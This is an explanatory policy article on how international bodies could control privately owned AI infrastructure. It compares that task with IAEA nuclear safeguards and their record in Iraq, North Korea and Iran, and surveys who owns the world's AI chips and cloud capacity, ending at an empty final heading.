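# International control of AI and the private ownership of AI infrastructure

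## What an international body would have to control, and what power it has

International control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the joint effort of states to agree on and enforce rules for how people make and use AI systems. The effort began in earnest around 2021 and has since produced declarations, scientific panels, binding law in Europe and a series of proposals for a world agency, some modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

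A small number of private companies, most of them under US or Chinese jurisdiction, own most of the chips, data centres, cloud services and AI models that international rules would govern. An international body would therefore have to control machines it does not own, in countries that may not have agreed to let it in. How much it could control depends partly on engineering (which parts of an AI system anyone can find, count and switch off) and partly on law.

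### How companies make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. Companies build frontier models with AI chips, which are processors designed for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100. "Compute" refers to both the chips and the processing power they supply. Very few firms can make these chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) found that TSMC of Taiwan manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds.

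The chips run in data centres, industrial buildings with heavy power and cooling equipment. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon's cloud division, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. The largest sites have grown much larger since then. Some developers own their data centres, while others rent capacity, often from a hyperscaler, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that runs cloud data centres at the largest scale.

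The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The model consists of layers of simple connected units, and when it makes mistakes, the training program adjusts the strengths of the connections. These strengths, called weights, form a very long list of numbers that holds everything the training run has produced. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

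After pre-training, developers post-train the model, refining it with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. They then add an interface, content filters and other software, and release the resulting system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is the system OpenAI has built around it. When a user sends a request, chips apply the model's weights to it and compute a reply, a process called inference. Sastry and colleagues estimate that inference takes perhaps a few dozen chips for a single copy of a model. Serving all the users together may take more hardware than training did.

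Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in AI capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing time during inference. A rule that covered only giant pre-training runs would therefore miss part of what now makes a model capable.

### What stays in place and what travels

A chip can do only one customer's work at a time, and whoever holds it can shut everyone else out, if necessary by cutting its power. Sastry and colleagues, three of whose lead authors worked at OpenAI, base their case for governing AI through compute on similar properties. People can detect, count and withhold the hardware, and few suppliers provide it. A whole data centre is even harder to move, because its owner would have to find another site with enough power, cooling and fast connections for the work. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) bases its account of national control on this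 constraint.

A model's weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and the necessary chips can run the model. Making another copy costs almost nothing. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, and they cannot undo the release. Hosting sites can remove the file, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that a determined user will find a copy elsewhere and can remove the safeguards. They also estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. If the gap stays that small, an order that stops a closed model will delay similar capabilities by some months, unless it also covers whoever publishes the next open-weight model.

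A company's weights can also be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers. Developers can also reproduce much of a stronger model's capability without its weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Algorithms spread most easily of all, as papers and code. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm.

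Hardware therefore gives an authority its best means of control, but that control has limits. Satellite images reveal most data centres, but an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, and a developer that learned to spread training over many smaller sites would be harder to detect. The bigger difficulty is that an authority cannot tell from outside a building what its computers are doing. To distinguish a frontier training run from a chatbot service or a weather forecast, it needs the operator's records or access to the machines, and both expose private data and trade secrets.

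### To know, to inspect, to stop

Control of AI infrastructure consists of three powers: to know, to inspect and to stop. Knowing means having information about what exists and how people are using it, such as how many chips a company holds, where they are, what it is training on them and what has gone wrong. This information can come from registers, satellites or the company itself. Inspecting means checking that information at the source by entering a site, examining machines and logs, questioning staff or probing a model. Stopping means being able to order a training run, data centre or service to shut down and have the order obeyed. Verification, which is checking whether a party does what it has agreed to do, relies on knowing and inspecting. Enforcement, which is what others do to a party that has broken a rule, requires the power to stop.

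Sastry and colleagues use a slightly different set: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Allocation means steering compute towards some developers and uses and away from others, which has more to do with who benefits from AI than with who can restrain it. They do not list inspection separately, but it deserves its own heading because an authority may receive reports without having the right to check them.

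Each power has a legal side and a practical side, and an authority can have one without the other. A court may lawfully order a developer to withdraw an open-weight model from circulation, but the order will have little effect. An engineer at a cloud company can shut down a customer's training run in minutes, even if no law requires it.

### What the United Nations can legally do

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter, the Assembly may discuss almost anything and make recommendations to the members or the Security Council. Its decisions have force inside the organisation, where it approves the budget, divides the costs among the members and can set up subsidiary bodies. It can therefore create and fund a panel on AI, but it cannot oblige a state, let alone a company, to answer the panel's questions.

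In November 2026, the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic matters, adopted a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The draft calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and, as a Russian diplomat explained it, for preventing a few companies and states from monopolising the technology. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December, but even a majority there would not require any company to give up chips.

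The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, because members agree under Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry them out. The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Its strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the Charter. It must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then call on states to interrupt economic relations and "means of communication" with the offender under Article 41, or use force under Article 42. The Charter's general bar on UN intervention in a state's domestic affairs does not apply to these enforcement measures. On paper, the Council could therefore declare a reckless training run a threat to the peace and require all states to cut off the chips and data connections behind it.

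The Security Council's voting rule makes this unlikely. A substantive decision needs nine votes and no permanent member voting against it, so the United States and China, whose companies such a measure would affect most, can each block it alone. In February 2026 the United States voted against even a scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2, and a US diplomat said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", as AP (2026) reported. She argued that authoritarian governments may influence international bodies and use them to spread their own model of surveillance. China, according to CNews, has called in the Security Council for restrictions and close cooperation on AI safety, and its ambassador accused "some major powers" of guarding a monopoly.

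The Security Council also faces obstacles short of a veto. *Aware but Unwired*, a study of the Council and AI from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, finds that the permanent members lack the consensus even to create a dedicated AI body or agenda item, and that nobody has worked out when AI would count as a threat under Article 39. The Council's practice developed around identifiable actors, mostly states. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) describes the difficulty this creates with cyberattacks, where private owners hold much of the infrastructure and the evidence is scattered across several jurisdictions.

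A veto can end the monitoring of a ban while the ban stays in force. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution that would have let UN experts continue monitoring the sanctions against Iran (The Siasat Daily, *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). The sanctions are still in effect, although Russia disputes that their return in 2025 was legal. A Russian veto in March 2024 also ended the monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. An AI ban with UN monitors would face the same risk each time the monitors' mandate came up for renewal.

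The UN Security Council has a precedent for regulating private actors in every country through their governments. Its *Resolution 1540* (2004), adopted under Chapter VII, required all states to pass and enforce laws forbidding non-state actors to make or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A resolution on AI could likewise require states to bind the people and firms within their jurisdiction. It would probably also face the same objection. SIPRI's *Appendix 11A. United Nations Security* records that most delegations in the debate on the draft of Resolution 1540 agreed with its substance, but a majority had reservations about a Council of fifteen legislating for everyone else.

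The remaining route is a treaty, through which states can found an organisation and give it whatever powers they choose, including inspection. Article 59 of the UN Charter lets the UN start negotiations for a new specialised agency. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, a rule that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codified in 1969. An AI agency without the United States and China might have very little compute to inspect, even with well over a hundred members.

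### One company, three states

Each of these bodies relies on a state with jurisdiction over a company to give that company orders. For AI, several states may have jurisdiction, as when a developer has its headquarters in state A, a data centre in state B and users in state C. The table shows what each government could do, assuming its legislature has given it the power.

| | State A (headquarters) | State B (data centre) | State C (users) |
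|---|---|---|---|
| Know | Order the company to report on its models and on its sites abroad | Demand records of chips, power use and customers from the operator | Require information about the service as a condition of sale |
| Inspect | Search the offices and question managers | Enter the building and examine the machines | Test the service from outside |
| Stop | Order a halt to training or to the service anywhere, and punish managers who refuse | Cut the power or seize the chips | Fine the company or block the service at home |

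State A's power extends furthest, because it can punish the people who give the orders. It can use that power to obtain information from abroad. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American service providers must produce data in their control in answer to a valid legal demand, wherever they store it. But A's inspectors cannot simply enter the building in B. Since the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Lotus* judgment of 1927, the accepted rule has been that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission. If B forbids the disclosure that A demands, the company must break one law or the other.

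State B's physical control of the machines gives it less power than it seems to. It may see that the chips are running at full load but be unable to tell what they are computing. If it cuts the power, the company loses the use of the hardware but can keep serving users from another country if it has a copy of the weights elsewhere. State C has even less power over the model itself. It can make access to its market expensive, which matters a great deal if the market is large, but the training continues outside its control. A fourth state, where the chips or the machines for making them are produced, could refuse to supply more.

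No international body appears in the table. One would gain a power listed there only if A, B or C lent it that power, or if the Security Council ordered them to act.

### What it would mean to have lost control

The common claim that states have lost control of the networks they regulate is worth testing, but it combines three losses that need different evidence. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, came close to making this claim when he warned the Security Council of an "uncontrolled race" in AI under pressure from commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry, as Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons* reports. He added that developing countries have had little influence over the technology.

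A state may lack ownership of AI infrastructure, knowledge of how it is used, or legal authority over the companies that run it. States plainly do not own most AI infrastructure, but this alone proves little about control, since governments close banks and ground aircraft that they do not own. A state lacks knowledge when its laws would let it act but it learns what happened late, or only from the company concerned. The sanctions on Iran, for example, remained in force after their monitors were gone. A state lacks legal authority when it knows what a foreign company is doing but has no means of compelling it to act differently. Only a lack of legal authority is a loss of control in the strict sense, though a long enough loss of knowledge has much the same effect.

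A state's control over AI infrastructure is a matter of degree. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026), drawing on studies of where compute is located, warns that a government that insists on keeping its citizens' data at home may still overestimate its control if foreigners own the chips and the supply chain. The same paper adopts the term "Compute Desert" for countries with no meaningful AI compute. Their governments never had domestic AI compute to lose control of, whereas the United States could lose a great deal of control because it has jurisdiction over so many of the leading firms.

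## The International Atomic Energy Agency: how the model works and where it failed

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand the technology behind them to an international authority. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power company, designed the plan. The committee doubted that inspection alone could work. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so an inspector at a nationally owned plant would have to guess what its owners intended. Under the committee's plan, an Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every activity it considered dangerous, from uranium mining to enrichment and plutonium production. National users could do safer work, such as medical research with isotopes, under licence. A government that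 ran its own enrichment plant would then be in violation whatever it intended to do with the uranium.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He had added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto them. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were in place.

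Moscow had good reasons to refuse. An authority with a pro-American majority would own mines and plants on Soviet soil and could vote for penalties that the Soviet Union could not block, while the United States would keep its bombs through a transition of uncertain length. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed that states ban and destroy the weapons first, work out controls later and keep the veto. The Americans replied that a ban without working controls would depend on trust. The Commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan also needed the approval of the Security Council, where Soviet opposition blocked it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

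President Dwight Eisenhower tried again with a smaller proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, which led to the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The states that wrote its Statute dropped international ownership. The agency helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they use it peacefully, but it can check only where a state has agreed. In the early years it mostly checked single reactors and shipments of fuel from abroad. The agency can punish a state only by withdrawing its own help, so serious penalties were left to the Security Council, where the veto still applied.

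The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 greatly widened the agency's reach by requiring every treaty member without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all its nuclear material. The five members with recognised arsenals, also the Security Council's permanent members, are exempt, though each has volunteered some civilian sites for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty.

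### From declaration to inspection

Safeguards are the agency's system of declarations, accounting and inspections for checking that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The process starts with the state's nuclear authority, which collects figures from public and private operators and sends the agency a list of the state's nuclear material and the design of each plant. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

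The original rule normally required a state to give the agency a new plant's design 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The current rule, which the agency calls modified Code 3.1, requires the design as soon as the state decides to build. Early notice lets inspectors compare the drawings with the construction site and look for problems such as a pipe that would carry material around the measuring points.

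The operator then keeps accounts of every quantity that enters or leaves each part of the plant. About once a year, the staff measure all the material present and compare it with the accounts. Inspectors check the accounts against the state's reports, count containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send samples to the agency's laboratories near Vienna. On a routine inspection, they may visit only agreed points inside declared plants.

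Since inspectors cannot watch a store of nuclear material all year, they close containers with seals that reveal tampering and leave cameras running. If the seals are intact and the footage is complete, inspectors do not have to measure the contents again. The agency calls this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If there is a gap in the record, inspectors have to measure everything again, and they may never find out what happened during the gap.

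When the agency considers a state's information inadequate, it can request a special inspection, which may cover places the state has not declared. In practice the state must still agree, although the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can declare access essential and urgent. The agency has hardly ever used the procedure.

Two later additions help inspectors detect secret plants. Since the 1990s inspectors have wiped surfaces with cotton cloths to collect the invisible particles that enrichment plants shed, and a laboratory can tell from a single particle how highly enriched the uranium is. Under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the Board approved in 1997, a state must also declare its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its makers of centrifuge parts, and inspectors can visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice. More than 140 states have brought the protocol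 into force, but it is voluntary. Without it, inspectors can tell fairly well whether declared material is still where it should be, but they can tell much less about undeclared material.

### How much is enough for a bomb

The agency measures its task in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20% of that isotope. The second figure counts only the uranium-235, so a state with uranium enriched to 60% reaches one significant quantity at about 42 kg of uranium (25 ÷ 0.6).

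An invented example shows how the accounts work and where they fail. A plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium ends its accounting year with the following figures. The standard error is the typical size of the measurement error.

| | Plutonium (kg) | Standard error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| In stock at the start | 300 | 1.0 |
| Received | 500 | 1.5 |
| Shipped | 480 | 1.5 |
| In stock at the end | 316 | 1.0 |

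The plant should have 300 + 500 − 480 = 320 kg left, and the staff found 316. The agency calls the missing 4 kg "material unaccounted for". If the four errors are independent, their combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(1.0² + 1.5² + 1.5² + 1.0²), or about 2.5 kg. Measurement error alone would then produce a gap of 4 kg or more about one year in seventeen. If inspectors accept a false alarm one year in twenty, they would raise the alarm at about 4.2 kg, so they would not flag this gap. They would catch the theft of a full significant quantity, 8 kg, about 93% of the time.

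If the plant were ten times larger and the errors grew in proportion, the combined error would be about 25 kg, the alarm would go off only at 42 kg, and the chance of noticing a missing 8 kg would fall to about 9%. Honest bookkeeping cannot fix this, which is why the agency relies so heavily on seals, cameras and frequent visits at big plants.

The agency is small for its task. Its regular budget in the mid-2020s has been a little over €400 million a year, and well over a third of that goes to verification. Rafael Grossi, its director general, told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before, at over 1,400 facilities, and had drawn conclusions about 179 states (Yeni Şafak, *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*). This comes to about ten days per facility. Shorouk News (2026), an Egyptian outlet covering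 the same briefing, puts the material under safeguards at about 250,000 significant quantities.

Inspections in difficult countries cost far more than the average. The IAEA (2025) estimated that applying the Additional Protocol in Iran and verifying Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal would cost €10.4 million a year. Voluntary contributions were to cover €4.6 million of that, so the agency depended on donors for nearly half the cost of its most sensitive work.

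### Iraq: inspectors looked where Iraq told them to look

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and put its declared material under safeguards. Through the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre near Baghdad, checked the reactor fuel and found it all present. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings of the same complex and at secret sites elsewhere. One method used calutrons, large electromagnetic machines of a type the United States had used for its first bomb. The inspectors had no right to enter those buildings and no information that gave them reason to try.

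An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait early in 1991. The war was not fought over Iraq's nuclear programme, because few people knew how large it was. The Security Council then made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire, and its Resolution 687 gave inspectors access to any site they named. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying calutron parts out of a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, and Iraq soon admitted to the enrichment work. Inspectors also learned that in 1990 Iraq had begun a rushed plan to make a single bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its safeguarded reactor fuel. The agency destroyed or removed what it found, and the last of the highly enriched uranium left the country in 1994.

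The agency failed in Iraq when it had only its ordinary inspection rights. It succeeded once it had extraordinary rights, which it gained only because Iraq had lost a war. In response, member states adopted environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol.

In 2003 the inspectors' information was accurate, but the governments that went to war did not act on it. Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that later searched the country, concluded that the programme had ended in 1991.

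### North Korea: detection without consequences

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. Plutonium slowly produces americium as it ages, so chemists can estimate when it was last purified. The inspectors' samples suggested several separations over about three years. The plutonium also did not match the waste that should have come from the same batch. US satellite photographs showed two places where North Korea might have hidden more waste.

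In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two North Korean sites. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the NPT. In April, about a year after the safeguards agreement had taken effect, the Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council. The agency had succeeded in detecting the breach years before North Korea tested a bomb.

The Council called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions, largely because China opposed them. North Korea suspended its withdrawal, and in 1994 the United States negotiated directly with it. Under the resulting Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian reactors. Inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, which held for eight years.

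The arrangement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium. In December North Korea openly removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The Board again reported the country to the Council, which took no action until 2006, the year North Korea conducted its first nuclear test. The sanctions that followed have not reversed the programme. UN experts monitored the sanctions for 14 years, until a Russian veto ended the monitoring in 2024, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026).

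### Iran: from near-daily inspections to almost none

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors visited Natanz the next February, and their samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles came from second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and later tests mostly supported this explanation. Such traces can show that nuclear material once touched a surface, but it may take years to establish whose material it was. The agency established that Iran had concealed nuclear work for about 18 years.

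Governments at first used the findings to bargain with Iran. Iran applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from December 2003 to February 2006, while it negotiated with France, Germany and the United Kingdom. After the talks failed, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered Iran to stop enrichment and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted for most of them. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended the sanctions in return for limits on enrichment and much closer monitoring.

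The United States left the deal in 2018 while the agency was still reporting that Iran kept to its limits. Iran then gradually exceeded them. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and the agency lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and tests centrifuges.

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance because the country had failed since 2019 to explain undeclared nuclear material and activities at several locations. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Its inspectors had carried out near-daily inspections until then, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

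The IAEA had detailed knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium until the attack on 13 June 2025. It estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg that day, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 60% material. Weapons usually need uranium enriched to about 90%. The 60% material contains some 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. A year later, the agency could not give the size, composition or location of any of Iran's enriched uranium stock. It also did not know the precise location of one of Iran's four declared enrichment plants, at Isfahan. Iran had declared the plant just before the attack and agreed to a visit, but the attack happened before inspectors could go.

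In September 2025 Grossi and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution on Iran's conduct. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and began the present war. Since then the agency has inspected only the Bushehr power plant, although 13 of the declared facilities were not hit in the 2025 strikes.

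Satellites can still show a new roof or a line of trucks, but they cannot measure the material inside a tunnel. Grossi told the Security Council on 27 October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the bombed sites. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026) points out that this undercuts President Trump's stated reason for the war. According to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*, Grossi added that "nothing replaces access to the facilities".

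On 13 November Grossi said the agency still could not rule out diversion and asked Iran to take gradual steps towards readmitting inspectors (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's demands had been met, according to the Arabic daily Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

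Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring under threat of attack, and that the United States and Israel have used the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times notes that military action followed agency findings twice in 18 months, though the timing does not prove that the findings caused the strikes. The agency replies that no state can suspend its safeguards obligations on its own. The agency seems to be right on the law, and Iran's security argument does not explain why it also kept inspectors out of most undamaged sites. But a government that expects inspectors' reports to help an enemy choose targets does have a strong reason to keep inspectors out.

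### From the Board to the Security Council

Article XII of the agency's Statute sets out what should happen after a violation. Inspectors report it to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off the agency's technical help and recall material it has supplied, but harsher measures are left to the Security Council.

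The Board consists of governments, which have discretion over what to call a breach. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium years earlier, some of it to a high level. The Board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of non-compliance. The decision was defensible because the amounts were small and South Korea cooperated, but the country's friendly relations with the Board's leading members may also have influenced it.

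The Board can also delay reporting a case to the Council. The UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, calls such reporting a "mandatory obligation" under the Statute. Yet by the four governments' own account, the Board put it off at meeting after meeting from June 2025 to give Iran time to change course. The Board referred Iran on 9 September 2026, some 15 months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions and Russia, China and Niger voting against.

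Within eight days of the referral, Russia and China vetoed the experts who were to monitor sanctions on Iran. The National reports that the Council's sanctions committee for Iran was already paralysed. It had no chair more than nine months into the year, and Russia and China had rejected all eight candidates for the expert panel. When Grossi came to brief the Council in October, the two countries voted against putting the matter on the agenda, but they lost because the veto does not cover procedural votes.

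The General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October but had no power to overturn it. The Council has also been unable to restrain the states that bombed the sites. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) lists resolutions to end the war among those vetoed in recent years.

The Board's 2006 referral of Iran to the Security Council led to sanctions within a year. By 2026 the Council's permanent members no longer wanted the same thing, although the agency's reporting was no worse and Iran's stock of enriched uranium was far larger.

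### The conditions that made safeguards workable

Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s. Nobody can say how much of this is due to safeguards, since American security guarantees and the expense of a bomb programme also discouraged many governments. Safeguards did give countries a way to show their neighbours that they were not building a bomb. South Africa, the clearest case, dismantled six bombs in secret, joined the NPT in 1991 and later opened its records, and the agency could account for the material. A cooperative government helped the inspectors there, as did several features of nuclear technology and its politics.

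Bomb material is scarce and hard to make. It has mass, gives off radiation and leaves particles behind, and unlike a model's weights, it can't be copied. The equipment for making it is also fairly rare. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports 6 to 59 manufacturers for each product on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

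The plants were also few and under close public supervision. Most belonged to governments, and private operators needed a licence that the state could take away. The agency could therefore deal with one authority in each country, which could order operators to open their records. Private ownership still caused trouble in the 1960s, when West German and Japanese companies feared that inspectors would steal their industrial secrets while American competitors escaped inspection. The United States and the United Kingdom offered in 1967 to put their civilian plants under safeguards, partly to meet that complaint. The standard safeguards agreement also obliges the agency to protect commercial secrets.

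Although they were Cold War rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They submitted identical drafts of the NPT in 1967 and pressed their allies to sign. It helped that the treaty exempted their own arsenals from inspection. The same exemption for the United States and China would leave an AI agency with little to inspect.

The NPT promises access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up the bomb, and the IAEA provides training, medical equipment and help with reactors. The agency also keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members whose normal supply fails, which gives them less reason to build their own enrichment plants. The bargain carries a risk, because civilian technology brings a country closer to a weapon. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada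 had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting states responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and since 1992 its members have generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to countries without safeguards on all their nuclear material. Belfield proposes a similar bargain for AI, in which only countries that accept oversight could import the most advanced chips.

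## Who owns the chips, data centres, cables and data

Companies own most AI infrastructure, whereas governments owned most of the nuclear plants that IAEA inspectors visited. At some points in the AI supply chain, one company has no real competitor.

### Machines and chips

Making the most advanced chips requires machines that print circuit patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. ASML, the only company that makes these machines, expected to be able to build 65 in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC*.

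TSMC leads the next step, fabrication. Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share* (2026) gives it 75% of the market for making chips that other companies have designed, up from 72% a year earlier. This figure includes chips for phones and cars. TSMC's share is higher for leading AI chips, almost all of which it makes, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, meaning the processing power of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Nvidia designed the chips that provide more than 60% of it. Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres, supplied much of the rest. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and its own chips provide about three quarters of that. The Chinese company Huawei is far behind,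 partly because of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### Data centres and cloud services

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine in Tennessee with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built with 200,000 Nvidia chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 such machines. Companies owned less than 40% of their combined performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The United States hosted about 75% of the 2025 total and China about 15%. The dataset includes only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers, so one large addition could noticeably change these shares. But the shift to private ownership is probably real, and it may be larger than measured because companies publish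 less about their machines than governments do.

Newer figures break down AI compute by owner. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. All five are American, and the 71% excludes other large American owners such as SpaceX, which has since taken over xAI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track where the chips are, so it can't be used to update the country shares from 2025.

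The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build the models. The table combines the ownership data with estimates of use in December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Compute in use (million H100-equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Google |
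| Anthropic | 1.19 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | SpaceX |

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, but the estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other work, including advertising systems and the AI products of other companies, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly rent nearly everything they use, so a government that wanted to stop either company could give the order to that company's cloud provider instead.

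The wider cloud market, which also includes ordinary storage and computing, is almost as concentrated. Customers spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon took 26% of that spending, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

Few countries host any of the hardware. Researchers at the University of Oxford examined 225 "cloud regions", clusters of linked data centres run by nine large American, Chinese and European providers. They found AI chips in 132 of them, spread over 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Only 24 of the countries had hardware for training models. Brazil was the only one in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. The researchers did not count smaller local providers, so a few more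 countries probably have some AI compute.

A count of regions does not measure their size. The census found 27 AI regions in the European Union and 26 in the United States, but the combined performance of the American supercomputers recorded by Pilz and colleagues was 17 times that of the European ones.

### Cables, data and models

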